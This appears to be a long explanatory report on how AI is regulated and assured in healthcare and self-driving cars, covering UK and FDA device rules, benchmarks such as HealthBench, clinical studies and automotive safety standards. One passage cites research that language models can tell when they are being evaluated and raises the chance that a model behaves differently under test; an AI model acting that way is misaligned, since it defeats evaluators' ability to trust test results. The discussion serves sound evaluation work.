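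### Who checks a product before sale

In the United States, a manufacturer can use the 510(k) route, which requires showing that its product is similar to one already sold. A new haemorrhage tool might reach hospitals because it resembles an older one. But if nobody measured whether the older tool helped patients, the comparison cannot show that the new one does.

In the UK, private organisations called approved bodies assess many devices on the regulator's behalf. Manufacturers of devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, can instead declare that their own products meet the requirements. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that the MHRA set up in September 2025, says that many AI products have entered the market this way, so the regulator knows little about their risks and benefits. It concluded that some of these products may need more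 than self-registration before use.

The Health Bill before Parliament could change who checks medical devices. It would allow a licensing system in which the MHRA assessed devices directly, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. The bill leaves the details to later regulations, so it is not yet clear which products would need a licence or what evidence their makers would have to provide.

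In the European Union, device makers must also comply with the AI Act, which places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Commission has also consulted on guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Arnold & Porter report that MedTech Europe, an industry body, wants to know whether a device that mixes learned and rule-based software counts wholly or only partly as AI.

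A haemorrhage detector might use a neural network to score each scan and an ordinary rule to flag every scan scoring above 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would leave the network unchanged but cause the tool to miss more bleeds. An assessment of the network alone would not detect this.

### The National Commission's evidence

The National Commission collected opinions on the UK's rules between December 2025 and February 2026. Of the 761 people and organisations that responded, 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance (HTN, *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). A later HTN article reports that 61% considered the clinical evidence requirements insufficient and 65% wanted more monitoring after sale.

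These figures reflect the opinions of people with an interest in the subject, and people who were content with the rules had less reason to reply. The figures don't measure how often AI devices harm patients. techUK reports that two-thirds of industry respondents had a different complaint, that the framework restricts innovation. Both criticisms could be right, because the same rules might let a weak product onto the market on its maker's own declaration and delay an update that would make a good product safer.

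The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all of them on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Acceptance did not change the law, and the first commitments are mostly to publish drafts and hold consultations. The MHRA announced these commitments in *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), and Burges Salmon set them out in more detail.

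| Reform | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Advance approval of planned updates | Draft guidance by December 2026 |
| Deciding which software is a device, and in which class | Consultation by spring 2027 |
| Timetable for all 44 recommendations | Published by spring 2027 |
| Staged authorisation of new products | To "explore" it, with no date for a decision |

### Approving updates in advance

Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future updates and the regulator authorises them in advance. The FDA already uses this approach, according to a legal article on Mondaq. HTN reports that the Commission recommended it for the UK because models need regular updates to keep working well and the current UK framework makes updating them difficult.

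The maker of the haemorrhage tool used in the invented hospital might want to retrain it twice a year on images from new scanners. A plan could allow this as long as each new version flagged at least 93% of the haemorrhages in a fixed test set. The plan could also state that detecting brain swelling would be a new use and require a separate application.

The plan's value would depend on the test. If the test set contained 200 haemorrhages, a version whose true sensitivity had fallen to 90% would still have about a 9% chance of passing. With 800 haemorrhages, the chance would be about 0.2%. Repeated attempts at the test could also inflate the score, so the regulator would need the test logs, as well as scans the company had never seen.

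Updates are harder to control when another company makes them, as with a clinical assistant built on a foundation model. Burges Salmon report that the MHRA will consider an opt-in "master file" for general-purpose models, along with guidance on documenting where a model came from and what a product depends on. In medicines regulation, a master file lets a supplier give confidential information directly to the regulator, so its customers can refer to the file without seeing it. A similar file could reduce a model developer's worries about trade secrets. But a developer that earned little from medicine might not opt in, and device makers would still have to rely on whatever it chose to tell them.

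### The AI Airlock

The MHRA tests possible rules on real products in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox it describes in *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026). Regulatory sandboxes are supervised programmes that let companies and regulators work through a problem together before the regulator writes general guidance.

For the second phase, the MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). The work covered three areas where rules written for unchanging devices cause difficulty: how far a product's intended purpose extends, how to validate its performance, and how to manage updates and monitor the product after sale.

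A regulator can learn from seven products where a rule is unclear or a test is impractical, but seven is too few to tell whether a new rule would make patients safer across the whole market. Companies that volunteer to work closely with a regulator may also be more careful than other companies.

The third phase opened for applications on 6 October 2026 and focuses on monitoring products in use. The government is providing £1.2 million a year for it until 2029. The MHRA has also set up a sandbox with Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust to study products in routine care. Arnold & Porter expect its first projects to include tools that identify patients with long-term conditions who are at higher risk of complications.

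### Staged authorisation

The Commission proposes letting hospitals use some new models before the evidence for full authorisation exists. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this with the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Hospitals would use a model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the manufacturer would have to demonstrate the model's safety and performance there before receiving fuller authorisation. HTN adds that participating hospitals would have to show they were ready to use AI.

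Staged authorisation would limit how many patients are exposed to an unproven product. Strigini had a similar concern about large fleets of self-driving cars. Suppose a regulator wanted evidence that delays caused by the haemorrhage tool seriously harm fewer than one haemorrhage patient in 1,000. By the zero-failure rule, it would need to see about 3,000 haemorrhage patients without any such harm. The invented hospital would take six years to see that many, but ten hospitals of the same size would take about seven months. If the tool turned out to be dangerous, the harm would be confined to those ten hospitals.

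An update during those seven months would restart the count, so the regulator would have to either prohibit updates during the supervised stage or decide how much of the old version's record to accept.

Results from well-prepared hospitals may also be too favourable, because their staff are probably better than average at noticing a wrong answer and their computer systems may cause fewer faults. Full authorisation would extend the tool to hospitals with neither advantage. Including some less prepared hospitals in a later stage, with extra support, would better show how the tool works there.

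Supervised use also can't show that a tool helps patients without a comparison, such as randomly chosen weeks with the tool switched off.

Patients would need to know about the arrangement. The Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the Commission, held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Accuracy was their top priority, and they saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. The Commission also heard from patients who wanted to be told when AI was involved in their care, and telling them matters more while the product is still on probation.

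### Why model errors go unreported

After a product goes on sale, regulators depend partly on reports from the people who use it. In the UK, clinicians and patients can report suspected problems with medicines and devices through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. But many clinicians do not know that the scheme covers AI devices, according to the summary of the Commission's evidence in Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*.

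Better publicity would help with that, but model errors are also hard to recognise as faults. A nurse can see when an infusion pump has stopped working. When the haemorrhage tool fails to flag a bleed, the scan stays in the queue and a radiologist finds the bleed an hour later. The radiologist may not think about the missing flag, or may reasonably see no fault to report, knowing that the tool misses about 5% of haemorrhages.

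A reporting scheme built around single incidents can therefore fail to detect a serious decline. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 95% to 90%, its misses at the invented hospital would double from about two a month to about four. But an unchanged tool would miss four or more in about one month in six by chance. No individual miss would look different from the earlier ones, and staff would need many months of records to be confident that anything had changed.

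Pooling the records would make the change much easier to detect. Across ten similar hospitals, expected misses would rise from about 21 a month to about 42, and chance would almost never produce an increase that large. The hospitals already have most of the data needed, because a radiologist reads every scan and writes a report. Someone has to compare those reports with the tool's flags and check a sample of unflagged scans, in case radiologists have started to miss the same bleeds as the tool.

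The Commission recommended more regular reports on how AI devices perform and a process for manufacturers to report worsening performance before it causes an obvious incident. It also recommended improvements to the Yellow Card scheme and fines for manufacturers that break the law. Regular performance reports would probably reveal a gradual decline better than extra incident reports would, because they can include the number of patients as well as the number of errors.

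The same problem affects the Commission's proposal for a public service where anyone could look up the safety record of a particular AI device, including adverse incidents. If 200 hospitals used a product with 40 reports and two hospitals used a product with five, the first might look worse despite having far fewer reports per hospital. The service would need to publish how widely each product is used. Even then, a product could have fewer reports because its users were less careful about noticing incidents or reporting them.

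### Who has to do the monitoring

A manufacturer can see how its software behaves across many hospitals but may not know which patients turned out to have the disease. A hospital has diagnoses only for its own patients and may not know when the manufacturer has changed the model. The Commission therefore proposed that contracts state which risk controls each side must provide. It warned that frontline staff could otherwise be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The NHS already has separate clinical safety standards for manufacturers (DCB0129) and for organisations that use their products (DCB0160).

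Contracts would not settle who pays when a patient is harmed. In each group that answered the Commission's call for evidence, between 77% and 88% of respondents said liability law was insufficient or had significant gaps. This uncertainty could also discourage hospitals from reporting a tool's errors, since their records may become evidence against them.

Monitoring also needs staff. The government plans an "AI Readiness Toolbox" to help hospitals judge whether they are prepared, and the MHRA will bring regulators and health bodies together to clarify their responsibilities. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, said that a system's performance can change once it is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but the sepsis and kidney models are independent reasons to expect such changes. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation,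 thinks the main test will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor these products at the scale required.

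## How can a generative system with open-ended inputs be tested for clinical use?

Suppose the invented hospital adds a chat assistant to its website. Patients describe a headache in their own words, and the assistant tells them to rest at home, see their family doctor or come to the emergency department. A few of these patients will have a brain haemorrhage. The hospital tested its CT tool by running it on past scans and counting the errors, but this works much less well for the assistant.

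### Why stored cases are not enough

The CT tool receives scans in a standard format and gives one of two answers, whereas a patient can type anything into a generative system. Just 20 facts that a patient might mention or leave out, such as a stiff neck or a recent fall, give more than a million combinations (2^20), before counting different wordings, languages and spelling mistakes.

The assistant can also give different advice to two patients who type the same message, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. If it answers 95% of test questions correctly, it may always fail on the same 5% of questions, or it may fail one time in 20 on every question. Testers can tell these two cases apart only by asking each question many times, which means more answers to grade.

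Errors can build up over a long conversation too. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of a serious error, a conversation with 20 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one. Testers also can't just replay old conversations, because once the assistant asks something that the nurse in the record didn't ask, the patient's recorded reply no longer fits. A person or another program has to play the patient instead.

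The company that sells the assistant probably didn't build the foundation model inside it. If the model runs on its owner's computers, even the company selling the assistant may have only black-box access to it. The model's owner can also change it, and *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) lists this among the problems facing the FDA.

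*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software cleared, recommends that the device's maker negotiate a contract that fixes the model's version and requires notice of changes. It also recommends rerunning the same test every night to catch unannounced changes. If the test has 1,000 questions, each with an independent 95% chance of a correct answer, the score could differ by about two percentage points from one night to the next by chance. The test would therefore catch a large decline quickly, but not a new error that affects one patient in 1,000.

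A maker can also limit what the language model decides. Innolitics gives the example of UpDoc, a product that the FDA cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation but a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions. Engineers can check such a protocol against a document, as they would for an infusion pump. They still have to test whether the model understands the patient. (MedTech Dive has reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, which is hard to reconcile with this clearance.)

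### The FDA's two axes of risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not draft or final guidance. The FDA states that the paper does not propose any policy change or specify what evidence companies must submit, and that it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Guidance may follow, since Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that Rick Abramson, the official in charge of digital health, told the news site STAT that this was the goal. It could take a while, because the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance came years later, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

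The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence has four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Innolitics reports several of the FDA's examples.

| What the function does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
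|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

The headache assistant would rank high on the second axis even though it only gives advice. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" to its answers would not make them less directive. The FDA is also considering a higher risk rating for products that patients use themselves, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. It would judge a chat product on realistic whole conversations, because a conversation that begins with general information can end by telling the patient what to do. An assistant that sent everyone to hospital would not count as safe, because unnecessary emergency visits are also a harm.

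Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk management standard. The match is only partial because a function's independence affects whether anyone will catch an error, but not how often it makes one. Two assistants could have the same position on the FDA's grid even if one gave dangerous advice ten times as often as the other, so the grid can help decide how much testing a product needs but cannot replace the tests. Covington adds that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would require for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the existing risk classes for devices.

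### Benchmarking and clinical confirmation

The FDA decided what to test by looking at how medicine assesses people. Medical schools and licensing bodies test a doctor's knowledge and reasoning on a sample of cases, rather than on every situation the doctor might meet, and then watch the doctor work under supervision. The FDA's version, which it calls a competency-based approach, has two stages before sale. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* likens them to board exams and supervised practice.

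The exam stage is benchmarking, which means running the product on large sets of test cases away from patients. The FDA lists ten areas that a benchmark could cover, depending on the product. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use even when a user tries to manipulate the product, and expressing uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including asking the right follow-up questions and calculating doses. Another is whether responses stay consistent when the same input is repeated or reworded, and another is how well the product performs for different groups of patients. The last applies to agentic products, which carry out several steps or use other software without step-by-step instructions, and it includes stopping for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

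One proposed rule would require makers to test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, because the foundation model's own scores don't reflect the instructions, filters and medical documents the maker has added. Another would require makers to fix the pass mark in advance and use graders independent of both the maker and the model's developer, including when the grader is a language model. The FDA is considering whether outside organisations could maintain the test sets, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This could keep the questions secret, which matters because a model's training data may include the answers to a public benchmark.

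Lenz mainly criticizes the FDA for not explaining where the pass marks should come from. For ordinary devices, makers derive them from design requirements, but nobody has worked out how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary so much. For questions without a single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. Those are quite different standards. If half of clinicians overlooked a warning sign, a product could overlook it just as often and still match the median.

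The second stage is clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five methods in rising order of rigour, and the table applies them to the headache assistant.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The assistant answers messages from past patients | It cannot ask those patients anything |
| Shadow deployment | It answers live messages, but only testers see the answers | It never holds a conversation of its own |
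| Standardised patients | Trained actors chat with it from a script | Actors may describe symptoms more clearly than patients do |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its advice in real cases | Clinicians may disagree |
| Prospective study | Patients use it and researchers follow them up | Few patients with a headache have a haemorrhage |

The FDA says not every product would need a prospective study. Standardised patients look like a sensible compromise for chat products, since actors can respond to whatever the assistant asks, but they are expensive. By the zero-failure rule, claiming a failure rate below 5% takes 59 successful conversations for each scenario. At ten minutes per conversation, testing 100 scenarios would take nearly 1,000 hours of acting. A language model could play the patient for much less money, but it would need to make the same mistakes and omissions as real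 patients.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments and describes their advice as widely varied. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies all responded.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, supports the two axes. It wants the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that does not legally count as a medical device. The FDA has not said which generative products it considers devices, so this exclusion could matter more to some companies than the grid.

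The disagreement over whether the FDA needs new rules predates the 2026 proposals. In January 2025, Al-Faruque reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (2025) that the device industry group AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. Lawyers also disagree about whether the 2026 proposals fit within those powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that they would almost certainly require new legislation, while Lenz thinks the testing before sale would fit existing processes and only the monitoring after sale might need new powers.

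The most consequential proposal may be to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after sale (quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that planned to file a comment, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is true, but its clients would also save money. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

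The safety of the trade depends on whether someone would notice the errors. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to two generative tools that draft chest X-ray reports. A radiologist corrects each draft, and these corrections would give a running count of errors. The headache assistant's worst error would be telling a patient with a haemorrhage to rest at home. That patient might go to another hospital or die at home, and the assistant's maker might never find out. The case for strong evidence before sale is therefore much better for the assistant than for the drafting tools.

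The FDA also asks about voluntary master files for foundation models, similar to those the MHRA is considering. It acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose anything.

### What an exam result implies about a model

In 2023, news outlets reported that ChatGPT had passed the US medical licensing exam, according to Digital Health Insights, but it was not given a licence. An exam covers a tiny part of what a doctor needs to know. It works for people because those who have the abilities it measures tend to have others that it doesn't measure. Someone who can answer hard questions about kidney failure has almost certainly spent years studying medicine and treating patients under supervision. That person can also recognise a patient who is about to collapse, and will know roughly the same things next month.

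These links come from how people learn, and there is little reason to expect the same ones in a model. A model can answer a specialist's question and then fail on a version that any doctor would consider equivalent. It may also have seen the exam questions during training. A model's blind spot also affects patients everywhere the model is used, not just one doctor's patients.

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a small change to exam questions affects models' scores. The researchers replaced the correct answer in 68 multiple-choice questions, of the kind used in licensing exams, with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model that had worked out the medicine should still have been able to reject the wrong options. Accuracy fell for all six models, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and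 about 38 for Llama 3.3-70B. The models are now old, 68 questions is a small sample, and the researchers didn't give the altered questions to doctors, who might also find them harder. Still, the large differences between these drops suggest that models with similar exam scores can have very different abilities.

Testers can examine a model more extensively than they can a doctor. They can run it on thousands of cases in a day, repeat each case 50 times and rerun the whole test after every update. The FDA's approach is reasonable if it uses this advantage to measure each competency directly. It would be much weaker if makers treated a good score in some areas as evidence about the rest.

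A model might also behave differently when it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83. Most of the tests were not medical, and a model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its answers.

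### HealthBench

Newer benchmarks use conversations instead of exam questions. One of the best known is OpenAI's HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues described in *HealthBench* (2025). It contains 5,000 conversations between a user and an assistant, each ending with a user message that the model has to answer. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the answers, such as whether the model advises emergency care. Each criterion adds or subtracts points. Another language model grades the answers, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

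OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 32% on the benchmark, and its later model o3 scored 60%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, o3 scored about 32%, and OpenAI reported 46% for GPT-5 in August 2025. Scores have risen quickly, but OpenAI wrote the benchmark, grades the responses with its own model and sells the models that do well on it.

An average over many criteria can hide a dangerous omission. Suppose an answer to a patient with a sudden severe headache can earn 10 points for advising an ambulance and 40 for other things, such as clear language and sensible questions. An answer that earns everything except the ambulance points scores 80%. HealthBench also measured how much answers vary by giving a model the same conversation 16 times and counting only the worst answer, which lowered o3's score by about a third. The worst score is more useful for a safety assessment because a patient usually asks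 only once.

HealthBench avoids the problem of replaying conversations by fixing everything up to the last message, so it can't show whether a model would have asked the right questions earlier or what the patient would have done with the answer.

### When people use the chatbot

The person using the system had a very large effect in an experiment from the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical situations. The participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any other source they liked, such as a search engine.

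| | Relevant condition named | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the comparison group on either measure. Many left out important details, and many failed to pick the right suggestion from those the chatbot gave them. If three-quarters of patients gave enough information and half of those recognised the right suggestion, a model that was right 95% of the time would produce the right result in only 36% of cases, because the success rates multiply.

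Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The hospital's headache assistant could make the same error, and testers who asked each question only once might miss it.

The researchers also had language models play the participants. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results didn't reliably predict which failures would occur. That is a serious problem for anyone hoping to replace actors with software. The study is limited because its participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The chatbots also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A maker that believes its product has solved the problem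 can repeat the experiment.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Generative tools may work better when clinicians use them. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the clinician should look at a possible error before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics.

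Independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool had much less effect at first, when 35–40% of visits ended with a red signal unresolved. Penda then coached its clinicians and tracked how they responded, and that share fell to about 20% among those with the tool. A benchmark of GPT-4o would have given the same score before and after the coaching.

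AI Consult avoided some of the problems in the Oxford experiment. It took its information from a clinician's notes, so patients did not have to know which symptoms mattered, and someone with medical training decided whether to follow its advice.

The evidence that patients benefited is weaker. Reviewers judged the written records, and a tool that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care. The groups didn't differ significantly in whether patients reported feeling better. Serious harm is rare in primary care, so even 40,000 visits may be too few to show whether the tool prevents or causes it. OpenAI employees also helped write the paper.

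## How are cars that use machine learning assured?

Like the headache assistant, a car on a public road can meet situations that nobody thought to test. Developers use machine learning mainly for perception, which means using cameras and other sensors to work out what is around the car. The industry has several safety standards for such systems and a sequence of tests that starts in simulation and ends in ordinary traffic.

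### Four standards for different failures

Suppose a car should brake automatically for pedestrians but drives into one. Different standards deal with different causes.

| Standard | Failure it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A fault in the electronics or software | The camera's processor crashes |
| ISO 21448 | The system works as designed, but the design is inadequate for the situation | Low sun dazzles the camera |
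| ISO/PAS 8800 | A weakness in a machine learning component | The training images included few people in wheelchairs |
| UL 4600 | A gap in the safety case for a vehicle without a driver | Nobody planned for a sensor that slowly gets dirty |

ISO 26262 adapts the general standard IEC 61508 to cars. It covers malfunctions, but a network can overlook a pedestrian in low sun even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448 covers these cases. Engineers list the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the car in them and change the design if the risk is too high. They also look for dangerous scenarios that nobody listed, and estimate how likely the car is to meet one they still haven't found. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) note in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* that ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

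ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives more detailed guidance on machine learning components, including on their training data and on how to argue that their remaining errors are acceptable.

UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole driverless vehicle. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to show when a claim in the safety case has failed. For example, a company might claim that its cars stop for school buses with flashing red lights. The indicator would count how often a car drives past such a bus. If the count exceeds a set limit, the claim is false and the company has to correct the car or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

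### Working out an integrity level

ISO 26262 assigns hazards an integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers rate the severity of the possible injury from 1 to 3, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous) from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that people can rarely avoid the harm. Adding the ratings reproduces the standard's table:

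7 = A, 8 = B, 9 = C, 10 = D

A hazard with a lower total needs only ordinary quality management.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards in SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians on country roads. It might brake for no reason, which they call ghost braking, or it might miss a pedestrian. Both can be fatal, but the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian and has no chance to counteract ghost braking. The table below converts these descriptions into ratings and adds assumed exposures for a vehicle following close behind (5% of driving time, a rating of 3) and a pedestrian in the way (less than 1%, a rating of 2). The last row rates a missed pedestrian for a driverless city taxi, which has people near its path more than 10% of the time.

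| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost braking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |
| Missed pedestrian, with a driver | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | None |
| Missed pedestrian, driverless taxi | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |

If the car has a driver, the failure to detect the pedestrian needs no integrity level, because the rating is based on the assumption that almost any driver would brake in time. That assumption is weaker if trust in the system makes drivers less attentive.

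For electronic parts, the target for level D is less than one dangerous random failure per 100 million hours. For software, the level determines which development methods the standard recommends. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that this approach hardly works for machine learning. Safety standards don't state how effective each method is, so nobody can choose equally effective methods for a neural network. The highest level in IEC 61508 corresponds to one failure per 10,000 to 100,000 demands, whereas models for common classification tasks make one error per 10 to 1,000 cases. Adler and Klaes propose that manufacturers instead use an assurance case to argue that their chosen measures are sufficient for their particular system.

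### From simulation to the road

Manufacturers simplify the task by restricting where and when a car may drive itself. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions under which it is designed to work, such as mapped city streets without snow.

Within that domain, engineers describe scenarios whose details they can vary. If the scenario is a pedestrian crossing the road, combining ten car speeds, five walking speeds, eight angles, ten starting distances and four kinds of light gives 16,000 versions. At ten seconds each, one computer could simulate them all in under two days. The simulator records where the pedestrian is, so nobody has to label the images. Engineers can also use search algorithms to concentrate on the versions closest to a collision.

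Simulating the whole car can reveal failures that testing the network on stored images would not. Failing to detect a pedestrian in one image may not matter if the network detects them a tenth of a second later, but failing in several images in a row could delay braking too long.

Simulation can also replay real crashes. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

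These results depend on how closely the simulator resembles real roads. Engineers can check the simulator's predictions on a closed track with a real car and a dummy pedestrian, though they can run far fewer tests there than in simulation.

Road deployment then proceeds in stages, usually with a trained driver on board at first. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, then began limited operation in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its own study. A company may have to shrink the domain again. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars entered active construction zones, and the company stopped freeway driving across the US (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars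 over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

### The SMIRK safety case

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case. Borg and colleagues published one for SMIRK's machine learning component, along with the code and data, for other researchers to examine and reuse. When SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A separate "safety cage" rejects images unlike the training data.

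The main safety requirement is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team divided this into measurable requirements for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. They include:

- identifying pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy
- missing at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres
- producing at most one false detection per 1,000 images
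- missing a pedestrian in no more than one of five consecutive images, in 99% of such sequences

The last requirement is stricter than it looks. If a network missed the pedestrian in 7% of images, and its misses were independent of each other, it would miss two or more images out of five in about 4% of sequences, so it would fail. Other requirements are that the network must work for pedestrians of any size and appearance, in any upright pose.

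The team followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning, which calls for 34 documents and other items of evidence. They kept the final test data separate from the training data, tested the complete system on a grid of simulated scenarios, and held formal inspections of the requirements and the data specification. The inspectors worked in automotive research but came from the same organisations as the team, so they were not independent.

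Borg and colleagues claim that their evidence is sufficient for the machine learning in SMIRK. But they took the 93% target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it was feasible for SMIRK, rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of deaths. Meeting the target therefore does not establish that the network is safe enough.

All the driving also took place in a simulator. The team found that this particularly limits the value of negative examples (images with no pedestrian). A simulator contains only the objects someone has modelled, so if SMIRK rejects simulated animals and traffic cones, that is weak evidence that it would reject the objects on a real road. The team also left out deliberate attacks and did not work out how SMIRK would operate alongside a car's other driver-assistance systems. Even with these limits and a very narrow operational design domain, the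 safety case was large.

### Waymo's crash record

As evidence of safety, Waymo compares its cars' crashes on real roads with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
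|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Three is a small number, but if the benchmark is right, a true reduction of less than about 85% would be unlikely to produce so few crashes. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation would suggest.

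The benchmark uses police reports and official mileage for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary greatly by location. It also raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%.

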